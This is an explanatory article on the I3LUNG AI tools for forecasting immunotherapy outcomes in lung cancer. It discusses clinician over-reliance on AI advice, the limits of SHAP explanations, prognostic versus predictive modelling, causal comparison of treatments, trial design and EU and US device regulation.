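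Physicians may find it harder to catch an AI tool's mistakes in prediction than in diagnosis. An oncologist who doubts a predicted response can't check it for weeks or months, while a radiologist can usually settle a doubt by looking at the image again.

#### Non-experts have the most to gain and to lose

UChicago Medicine considers the larger gain among non-experts promising for community hospitals, which may have no lung cancer specialist. Research on X-rays supports this when the advice is correct. Gaube's group later repeated the experiment using only correct advice, sometimes adding arrows that pointed to the relevant part of the image. In *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, the arrows raised accuracy by 5.7% among internal and emergency physicians. The gain among radiologists was 3.4%, which could easily be due to chance. Non-experts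 given arrows and advice labelled as AI were right 87% of the time, compared with 88% for radiologists given advice labelled as human, without arrows.

But non-experts also followed wrong advice more often in the earlier experiment. *Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection* notes that junior doctors likewise gain most from correct AI advice and are the easiest to mislead. This is a particular concern for I3LUNG because the model was less accurate in outside patients. At a community hospital, the tool may therefore make more errors and be used by the physicians least able to spot them.

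Physicians may not notice such a fall in accuracy. In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, researchers made an AI system gradually less reliable while 48 participants used it. Only six mentioned the decline afterwards, and 18 reported it when asked directly whether the system had changed. Seeing the advice after making their own judgement did not help them notice. Their trust in the system and confidence in their answers fell a little, so they may have sensed a problem without identifying it. A hospital that adopts I3LUNG would have to compare its predictions with patients' outcomes regularly rather than rely on its doctors to notice a decline.

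### Whether explanations help

The I3LUNG tool provided explanations for its predictions. Yesil does not describe them, but the Milan group's earlier models used SHAP values, which show how much each input raised or lowered a prediction. In theory, a physician can use an explanation to catch a mistake. If the tool predicts a poor outcome mainly because of a high NLR, and the physician knows that steroids probably raised it, the physician can give the prediction less weight.

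This works only if the physician understands the inputs. Between 2022 and 2024, researchers interviewed 13 clinicians in Austria, Italy and Germany about a planned AI tool for detecting cachexia, a severe wasting syndrome, in people with lung cancer. They showed the clinicians a SHAP explanation for an imaginary patient. The inputs were measurements of organs, muscle and fat from PET/CT scans. Seven clinicians said at first that they were familiar with these inputs, but some of them knew little more than the names. Ten of the 13 said they could not use the explanation to judge whether the prediction was valid. Only two said they could, both specialists in nuclear medicine, who work with such scans but don't usually treat the patients.

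I3LUNG's explanations should be easier to use if its inputs resemble those of the 2023 model, which include measures oncologists already know, such as ECOG grade. Clinicians in other fields have also liked SHAP. Most of the heart specialists interviewed for *Prescribing a dose of transparency* found it excellent for a quick overview, though many also wanted other explanations, such as how the prediction would change if an input changed. In *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?*, clinicians generally rated SHAP the easiest to understand of three methods. But they went along with the AI 86% of the time on average, which the researchers saw as a possible sign of over-reliance.

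*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) tested whether explanations help people find errors in AI advice, using advice that was right in 75% of cases. Some participants saw only the overall advice, while others also saw explanations and separate advice from each kind of data. The added information made people more likely to follow the AI's advice, whether it was right or wrong. They followed correct advice in 77.4% of cases, compared with 67.8% for those who saw only the overall advice, and overrode wrong advice in 35.4% of cases, compared with 43.8%.

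The fuller display still led to more correct decisions overall, 66.9% compared with 61.8%, because the advice was usually right. If people kept following and overriding advice at the same rates, the benefit would disappear once the advice was right less than about 47% of the time.

Supporting evidence can have the same effect on physicians. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) looked at cases where a physician and a language model gave different answers. When the physician was wrong and the model right, the share of physicians who switched rose from 34% to 77% if a citation seemed to support the model. When the physician was right and the model wrong, the share who kept their answer fell from 92% to 35% with such a citation. Helpful changes still outnumbered harmful ones by nearly five to one.

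The I3LUNG experiment can't show what the explanations contributed, because it seems not to have included a version of the tool without them. A SHAP explanation for a wrong prediction would list real facts about the patient, such as a high LDH, and could look as convincing as one for a correct prediction.

### A better experiment

A stronger test would use patients from hospitals that took no part in training the tool, and each physician would judge each case only once. Each physician would see a random 50 of the 100 cases with the tool and the other 50 without it. About ten physicians would then judge each case with the tool and about ten without it, so differences between cases or physicians would largely cancel out.

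*Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026) used a simpler version of this idea. The researchers gave 228 physicians four to six cases each, with AI advice on all but one randomly chosen case. The cases without advice showed how well the physicians did on their own. The researchers deliberately chose complex cases, on which their model did less well, so the experiment also tested how physicians handle imperfect advice.

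To study physicians who form an opinion before consulting the tool, researchers could have all the physicians read the cases twice and give only half of them the tool the second time. Suppose the AUC rises from 0.72 to 0.87 among those with the tool, and from 0.72 to 0.76 among those who reread the cases without it. The tool would then account for 0.11 of the 0.15 gain. Another group could get the prediction without the explanation, and another could get a simple score such as LIPI, to test whether physicians need an AI model.

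The researchers would also report the results separately for patients whose outcomes the tool predicted correctly and those it got wrong. They would ask the physicians, both before and after showing them the tool's prediction, which treatment they would choose. A physician who correctly lowers their estimate of a patient's chance of response from 40% to 20% may still prescribe the same drug, because the alternatives look no better.

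## Whether a predicted outcome can guide the choice of treatment

I3LUNG's 2026 models forecast how patients will fare on immunotherapy. To choose between two treatments, an oncologist needs to know how a patient's outcome would differ between them, and even a perfect forecast for one treatment is not enough to work that out. The team nevertheless presents its tool as an aid to this choice. Prelaj told Tgcom24 that it will help tailor treatment to each patient, and VHIO describes the aim as a tool that recommends treatments.

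### Prognostic and predictive markers

A *prognostic* marker indicates how a patient will fare, while a *predictive* marker indicates how much one treatment helps compared with another. ECOG grade is mainly prognostic, because frail patients tend to die sooner on any treatment. An *EGFR* mutation is predictive for the choice between chemotherapy and an EGFR-targeted drug, because only patients with the mutation tend to do better on that drug.

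PD-L1 is more predictive for some treatment choices than for others. *Treatment Strategies for First-Line PD-L1-Unselected Advanced NSCLC* reports trial hazard ratios for progression or death compared with chemotherapy, where a ratio below 1 favours immunotherapy. In patients with PD-L1 below 50%, immunotherapy alone was no better than chemotherapy in the MYSTIC trial, with a ratio of 1.05. In KEYNOTE-189, which gave pembrolizumab with chemotherapy, the ratio was 0.57 for patients with PD-L1 from 1% to 49% and 0.67 for those below 1%. A low PD-L1 score is therefore a reason against using immunotherapy alone, but not against combining it with chemotherapy.

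The effect of adding chemotherapy to immunotherapy for one patient is:

effect = Y₁ − Y₀

Y₁ is the patient's outcome with chemotherapy and Y₀ is the outcome without it. Nobody can observe both, so researchers estimate the average effect in patients with the same characteristics. Suppose there are two groups of 100 patients:

| | Alive at two years with chemotherapy | Alive at two years without | Effect |
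|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 60% | 58% | 2 points |
| Group B | 25% | 10% | 15 points |

An outcome model would correctly score group A far above group B, but chemotherapy helps group B much more. If doctors added chemotherapy only for group A, the patients with the better forecast, 70 of the 200 patients would be alive at two years, compared with 83 if they added it only for group B.

Adding chemotherapy for everyone with a poor forecast would work here, but not in general. Suppose people in another group, C, are too frail for chemotherapy, and 8% of them survive without it and 5% with it. Groups B and C have almost the same outlook without chemotherapy, but it helps B and harms C.

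The problem is greatest when the choice is whether to give immunotherapy at all. Everyone in the I3LUNG study received it, so the data do not show how they would have fared without it. UChicago Medicine suggests that identifying likely responders at diagnosis could avoid unnecessary toxicity and cost. But to withhold the drug from unlikely responders, doctors would need to know that those patients would do at least as well on another treatment. A patient with a 15% chance of responding to immunotherapy might have a 30% chance of responding to chemotherapy, or only a 5% chance. If the chance were 5%, immunotherapy would still be more likely to produce a response.

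### Forecasts depend on past treatment choices

A model that ignores treatment still depends on it. According to *The risks of risk assessment* (2024), such a model implicitly assumes that doctors will go on choosing treatments as they did in the past. If a share p of the patients in a group had chemotherapy, and doctors chose them without regard to their outlook, the model's forecast for the group is:

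forecast = p × survival with chemotherapy + (1 − p) × survival without it

If 80% of group B had chemotherapy, the forecast is 0.8 × 25% + 0.2 × 10%, or 22%. If only 20% had it, the forecast is 13%. Neither forecast matches a patient's chance of survival, which is 25% with chemotherapy and 10% without it.

Acting on a predicted outcome can harm patients. *From algorithms to action* (van Amsterdam, de Jong and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a model that predicts survival in stage IV lung cancer from how fast the tumour grew before treatment. Patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner, so a doctor might decide that they will not live long enough to benefit from palliative radiotherapy. But fast-growing tumours are more sensitive to radiation, so the doctor would withhold it from the patients it helps most.

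A check of the model's accuracy would miss this harm. Suppose there are 100 patients with each kind of tumour, and all of them received radiotherapy until doctors began to use the model:

| | Everyone has radiotherapy | Only patients with slow-growing tumours have it |
|---|---|---|
| Fast-growing tumour, alive at one year | 30 of 100 | 10 of 100 |
| Slow-growing tumour, alive at one year | 50 of 100 | 50 of 100 |
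| AUC of the model | 0.60 | 0.74 |

Withholding treatment leads to twenty more deaths within a year, but the AUC rises because those deaths match the model's poor forecasts. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (2023) therefore recommends judging such models mainly by how they change treatment and patients' outcomes. Using I3LUNG could also lead to more deaths and a higher AUC if doctors stopped immunotherapy early in patients with low scores.

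### What a forecast is still good for

A forecast is enough for some decisions. A patient deciding when to stop working, for example, can use a well-calibrated survival estimate without knowing how another treatment would have turned out. People newly diagnosed with lung cancer want to know their prognosis, according to *The impact of decision tools during oncological consultation with lung cancer patients*, a review from the I3LUNG project.

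A poor forecast could also prompt closer follow-up, such as an earlier scan. In a study covered in The ASCO Post's *Personalizing First-Line Therapy in NSCLC*, doctors used blood tests during treatment to decide which patients on pembrolizumab should also get chemotherapy. Only 17.5% of patients had chemotherapy during the study, whereas 37.5% would have had it if doctors had used PD-L1 alone. Median progression-free survival was 11.0 months. Rotow, one of the researchers, called the approach feasible, but these figures don't show whether patients did as well as they would have on standard treatment.

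Doctors could also suggest a clinical trial of a new drug to patients who are predicted to do poorly on standard treatment. A randomised trial would test whether the new drug is better for these patients, so doctors wouldn't have to assume that it is.

Forecasts could help doctors choose treatment if the treatment lowers everyone's risk by the same proportion, because patients at higher risk then gain more from it. Cutting the risk of death by a fifth would save 16 of 100 patients who have an 80% risk, but 4 of 100 who have a 20% risk. Van Amsterdam and colleagues note that the risk without further treatment is useful in deciding on drug treatment after breast cancer surgery. But a model has to estimate that risk under one specified treatment, and I3LUNG's patients probably had several. The PD-L1 results also show that immunotherapy does not lower everyone's risk by the same proportion.

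A forecast seemed to help with treatment choice in a study of advanced urothelial cancer, which usually starts in the bladder. The study, described in *Causal AI for cancer immunotherapy* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026), used machine learning to identify the third of patients at highest risk of early death. When the researchers excluded these patients, pembrolizumab's survival advantage over chemotherapy became clearer, perhaps because immunotherapy takes time to work. The researchers could make this comparison only because their data included patients on both treatments. Zhao and colleagues advise caution because the study has appeared only as an abstract.

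### Comparing treatments from existing records

I3LUNG's retrospective cohort probably includes patients who had immunotherapy alone and patients who had it with chemotherapy, so the team could compare the two treatments. The comparison is difficult because doctors chose which treatment each patient received.

*Outcomes with frontline immune checkpoint inhibitors*, a study of lung cancers with *BRAF* mutations, shows how misleading a direct comparison of treatment groups can be. Median survival was 23.1 months in 25 patients on immunotherapy alone and 17.2 months in 31 patients who also had chemotherapy. Chemotherapy is unlikely to have caused this difference. Much of it is probably due to PD-L1 scores, which were 50% or more in 89% of patients with a result in the immunotherapy-only group, compared with 30% in the group that also had chemotherapy.

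Researchers can correct for known differences between treatment groups by weighting each patient by 1 ÷ (the chance that a similar patient would receive the same treatment). In the earlier invented example, where doctors gave the combination mainly to sicker patients, 36% responded to the combination and 44% to immunotherapy alone. Of the 100 patients with a lot of cancer, 80 had the combination, so each of them counts as 1 ÷ 0.8, or 1.25 patients. The other 20 had immunotherapy alone, so each counts as 1 ÷ 0.2, or 5 patients. After the same step for patients with little cancer, the response rates are 45% for the combination and 35% for immunotherapy alone, which recovers the true benefit of 10 percentage points.

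This works only if the records include everything that affected both the doctors' choice and the outcome, and if every kind of patient had some chance of receiving either treatment. If doctors always add chemotherapy when a tumour presses on an airway, weighting cannot show how those patients would do without it.

The study also has to start follow-up at the right time. Zhao and colleagues recommend that researchers first describe the randomised trial they would ideally run, then select and analyse records to match it. They outline such a trial comparing immunotherapy alone with immunotherapy plus chemotherapy. It would include only patients with untreated metastatic NSCLC who could have either option, and it would follow them from the treatment decision or the first dose. Starting at the first scan would leave out everyone who died before it.

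### A-STEP

A-STEP (Attention-based Scoring for Treatment Effect Prediction) directly estimates how much a patient would gain from adding chemotherapy to immunotherapy. Saad, Al-Tashi, Hong and colleagues developed the model from the records of 2,300 patients (*Machine-Learning Driven Strategies for Adapting Immunotherapy in Metastatic NSCLC*, 2025). Of these patients, 1,077 came from Dana-Farber, 750 from MD Anderson, 393 from the Stand Up To Cancer cohort and 80 from the Mayo Clinic.

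A-STEP uses 28 genomic and 6 clinical inputs. It calculates benefit scores with five functions and combines them. The reduction in risk of progression within three months was 13% to 23% greater with the combined score than with the separate scores. A-STEP recommended a change of treatment for more than half of the patients, and it usually favoured adding chemotherapy.

The researchers then ran a simulation on patients from outside the training data. Those who happened to receive the treatment A-STEP recommended did better over two years. The hazard ratio for progression or death was 0.60 among patients on immunotherapy alone and 0.58 among patients who also had chemotherapy.

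Patients whose treatment matched A-STEP's recommendation did better in both groups, which makes the two ratios together more convincing than either alone. If A-STEP had merely identified patients with a good prognosis and recommended immunotherapy alone for them, the patients whose treatment matched would have done better in the first group but worse in the second.

However, the doctors' reasons for choosing treatments could produce the same pattern. Some patients who had immunotherapy alone against A-STEP's recommendation may have been too frail for chemotherapy. Others who had chemotherapy against its recommendation may have had cancer that was growing dangerously fast. Both groups would do badly, and the model's 34 inputs may not capture the reasons. The three-month measure may also favour chemotherapy, which often acts sooner than immunotherapy. MD Anderson's *Machine learning model improves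 treatment selection in non-small cell lung cancer* (2025) acknowledges that this use of the model needs continued validation.

Data from a randomised trial would give a fairer test, because chance decides who gets which treatment. Van Amsterdam and colleagues describe averaging the outcomes of patients whose random assignment matched the model's recommendation. For groups A and B, adding chemotherapy only in group B gives an average survival of (58% + 25%) ÷ 2, or 41.5%, compared with 35% for adding it only in group A. PERSEE, which compared immunotherapy with and without chemotherapy in patients with high PD-L1, could be used to test A-STEP this way if its researchers have the necessary gene results.

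The developers of Path-IO, MD Anderson's slide model, are more cautious about treatment choice. Rukhmini Bandyopadhyay, who presented it, told AACR that the model may have predictive value in some subgroups, but that more research is needed to predict which type of immunotherapy would help a patient. All the patients in the study took checkpoint inhibitors, so the study also can't show how much they gained compared with another kind of treatment.

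### Weighing benefit against harm

The I3LUNG models predict response and survival, but the choice of treatment also depends on side effects. One of the most serious side effects of immunotherapy is pneumonitis, an inflammation of the lungs that can be fatal. The ASCO Post's *Lung Cancer AI Model May Predict Pneumonitis Risk From Immunotherapy* (2026) describes CIPHER, a model that uses the CT scan taken before treatment to estimate the risk of pneumonitis.

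The researchers first trained CIPHER to represent the general appearance of lungs, using 590,284 CT slices from 2,500 patients with NSCLC. They then adjusted it using scans from 254 patients who had immunotherapy without developing pneumonitis. It apparently works by flagging lungs that look different from those of the 254 patients.

The outside test used 116 patients from Johns Hopkins, 20 of whom developed pneumonitis. The AUC was 0.83. CIPHER flagged 16 of the 20 patients with pneumonitis and 16 of the 96 without it, so half of its warnings were false. With only 20 cases, the true detection rate could be anywhere from about 56% to 94%. Pneumonitis was also unusually common in this group, at 17%, compared with 9.5% (33) of the 347 patients the developers started with. At the lower rate, about two-thirds of the warnings would be false. The researchers say CIPHER needs prospective studies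 before any routine use.

Predicting immune-related pneumonitis comes closer to estimating a treatment effect than predicting survival does. The risk of this pneumonitis without a checkpoint inhibitor (Y₀) is close to zero, so nearly all of the predicted risk is due to the drug. But the score doesn't show how much benefit a patient would lose by avoiding the drug. It also doesn't show whether to add chemotherapy, because the patient would take a checkpoint inhibitor either way.

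Zhao and colleagues propose combining benefit and harm in one formula:

net benefit = w₁ × benefit − w₂ × toxicity − w₃ × burden

The weights express how much each of these matters. Suppose chemotherapy causes serious side effects in an extra 20 of every 100 patients. Ignoring burden, if one serious side effect counts a fifth as much as one death avoided, the net benefit is 2 − (0.2 × 20) = −2 for group A and 15 − (0.2 × 20) = 11 for group B. If a side effect counts only a twentieth as much, group A's net benefit rises to 1. Group B therefore benefits from chemotherapy with either weight, but the decision in group A depends on the patient's priorities.

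### The prospective phase and its tools

According to a UChicago Medicine release, the prospective phase will let the researchers focus on "treatment optimization". The planned size of this phase is probably still about 200 patients, the figure in the registered plan reproduced by the National Cancer Institute, in the CORDIS progress report and in the study listing on UChicago Medicine's website. The release's figure of more than 2,000 is probably a mistake. The registered plan gives "more than 2,000 patients" as the size of the retrospective group, so the release's figure may have come from there.

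A prospective phase of 2,000 patients would also be hard to complete. The retrospective group has 2,396 patients from about ten years of treatment, or roughly 240 a year. At that rate, enrolling 2,000 would take more than eight years, but VHIO expects final results by May 2027. The project may have expanded since the team wrote the plan, but a phase that large would need a much longer schedule.

Even a larger prospective group could not show whether immunotherapy is the right choice, because all of its patients start on immunotherapy. The study could compare immunotherapy with and without chemotherapy, but 200 patients are too few to do this well. Suppose half of them also receive chemotherapy, and 50% of these respond, compared with 40% of the others. The margin of error on this 10-point difference would be about 14 points. To learn whether one kind of patient benefits more than another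 from added chemotherapy, the researchers would have to compare two such differences, each measured in half of the patients, and the margin would grow to about 27 points.

The project is also developing software for physicians and patients. The team plans to study whether the forecasts in the physicians' software, called the Physician Decision Support System, help oncologists make decisions and whether they reduce mental fatigue and uncertainty about which option to choose.

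The patient tool, IPDAS, explains the disease and the treatment options. Patients can enter how they rate their quality of life and what matters to them, such as avoiding side effects or a long course of treatment. The tool then suggests options to discuss with their doctor. VHIO reported in 2025 that a validated prototype was available and that it included survival and quality of life for each treatment. The team plans to test whether using it in consultations improves shared decision-making and communication between doctor and patient. A separate phone app records patients' quality of life.

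Showing survival figures for each treatment option encourages patients to compare the options. This comparison is reasonable if the figures come from randomised trials in similar patients. If they come from records of patients whose doctors chose the treatment, it could mislead in the same way as the comparison in the *BRAF* study. The source of the figures in IPDAS is not known.

### What a randomised trial of the tool would measure

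To find out whether using a model helps patients, van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend a *cluster randomised trial*, in which researchers randomly choose which groups of clinicians, such as hospital departments, get access to the tool. Randomising whole groups prevents doctors from applying what they learn from the tool to patients meant to receive usual care.

Such a trial would first measure how often the tool changes treatment, because it is unlikely to affect survival otherwise. The trial would then compare overall survival, side effects and quality of life between the two sets of departments, and could also compare costs and how well patients understood their options. Van Amsterdam and colleagues add that the analysis has to account for patients' preferences, because some accept a shorter life in return for less discomfort.

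The trial would have to be large. Suppose the tool changes treatment for a third of patients, and two-year survival among them rises by 15 points. Overall survival at two years would rise by 5 points, perhaps from 40% to 45%. To have an 80% chance of detecting this, an ordinary trial needs about 1,530 patients in each arm. A cluster trial needs more, because patients in the same department tend to have similar outcomes. The number increases by this factor:

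1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Here m is the number of patients in each department, and ρ measures how similar their outcomes are. With 50 patients per department and a ρ of 0.02, the factor is 1.98, so each arm needs about 3,000 patients. The trial would then be more than twice as large as the whole retrospective study.

A cluster trial would still not show whether a forecast for a particular treatment is correct, because doctors in both arms would choose treatments for their own reasons. Researchers can check such forecasts in trials that randomise individual patients. For example, the team could apply the I3LUNG models to completed trials that compared immunotherapy with chemotherapy. If patients with high scores did much better on immunotherapy than on chemotherapy, while patients with low scores did no better, the score would be predictive as well as prognostic.

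### What regulators would require

The registered plan describes the intended product as a medical device, and CORDIS lists the EU's AI Act among the laws the project is considering. EU rules on both medical devices and AI would apply.

The Medical Device Regulation covers software that its maker intends for diagnosis, prediction, prognosis or treatment of disease, including tools that only forecast survival. If laboratory results largely determine the output, the parallel regulation for diagnostic tests may apply instead. Under the device rules, software that informs treatment decisions is at least class IIa. It is class IIb if a wrong decision could cause serious deterioration in health, and class III if it could cause death or irreversible deterioration. A tool that influences cancer treatment would probably be in one of the two higher classes. The maker would need an independent assessor,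 called a notified body, to review its clinical evidence and quality controls before sale, and would have to monitor the tool's performance afterwards. Hospitals that build software for their own use face lighter rules, but only if no equivalent product on the market meets their patients' needs.

The AI Act classifies AI as high-risk when it is part of a device that a notified body must assess. The developer must use training data that suit the places where doctors will use the tool, which matters for I3LUNG because its accuracy is uneven in outside patients. The developer must also keep technical records, state the tool's accuracy, and design it so that people can oversee it and guard against relying on it too much. As of late 2026, these duties do not yet apply to medical devices. The Act originally set August 2027 as the start date, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed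 allowing a delay until August 2028. In December 2025, the Commission also proposed changes to the device rules, including how they classify software.

In the United States, the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some decision-support software from device regulation. To qualify, the software must not analyse medical images, and it must use the kind of medical information that doctors normally use. It must also support health professionals and let them review the basis for its recommendations, so that they don't rely mainly on the software. The I3LUNG model that reads CT scans and slides would not qualify because it analyses medical images, and the patient tool would not qualify because it advises patients directly.

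It is less clear whether the clinical and blood model qualifies for the exemption. The FDA's 2022 guidance excluded software that gives a risk score for a specific disease. Its revised guidance of January 2026 is more lenient towards some software that gives a single recommendation, but doctors must still be able to review the reasoning behind it. A list of SHAP values might not be enough, because it doesn't show how well the model works in similar patients.

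If the FDA treated the tool as a device and no similar product was on the market, the developer would probably need either a De Novo classification, which is for new devices of low to moderate risk, or full premarket approval. The FDA can also approve a plan for future updates in advance, which could matter for I3LUNG because the developer would have to retrain the models as drugs such as ivonescimab come into use.

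In both the EU and the United States, the evidence regulators expect depends on what the maker says the tool is for. The maker needs evidence of accuracy for a tool meant to estimate survival on immunotherapy, and evidence about the effect of adding chemotherapy for a tool meant to identify which patients should have it added. I3LUNG's published results do not provide evidence about that effect.
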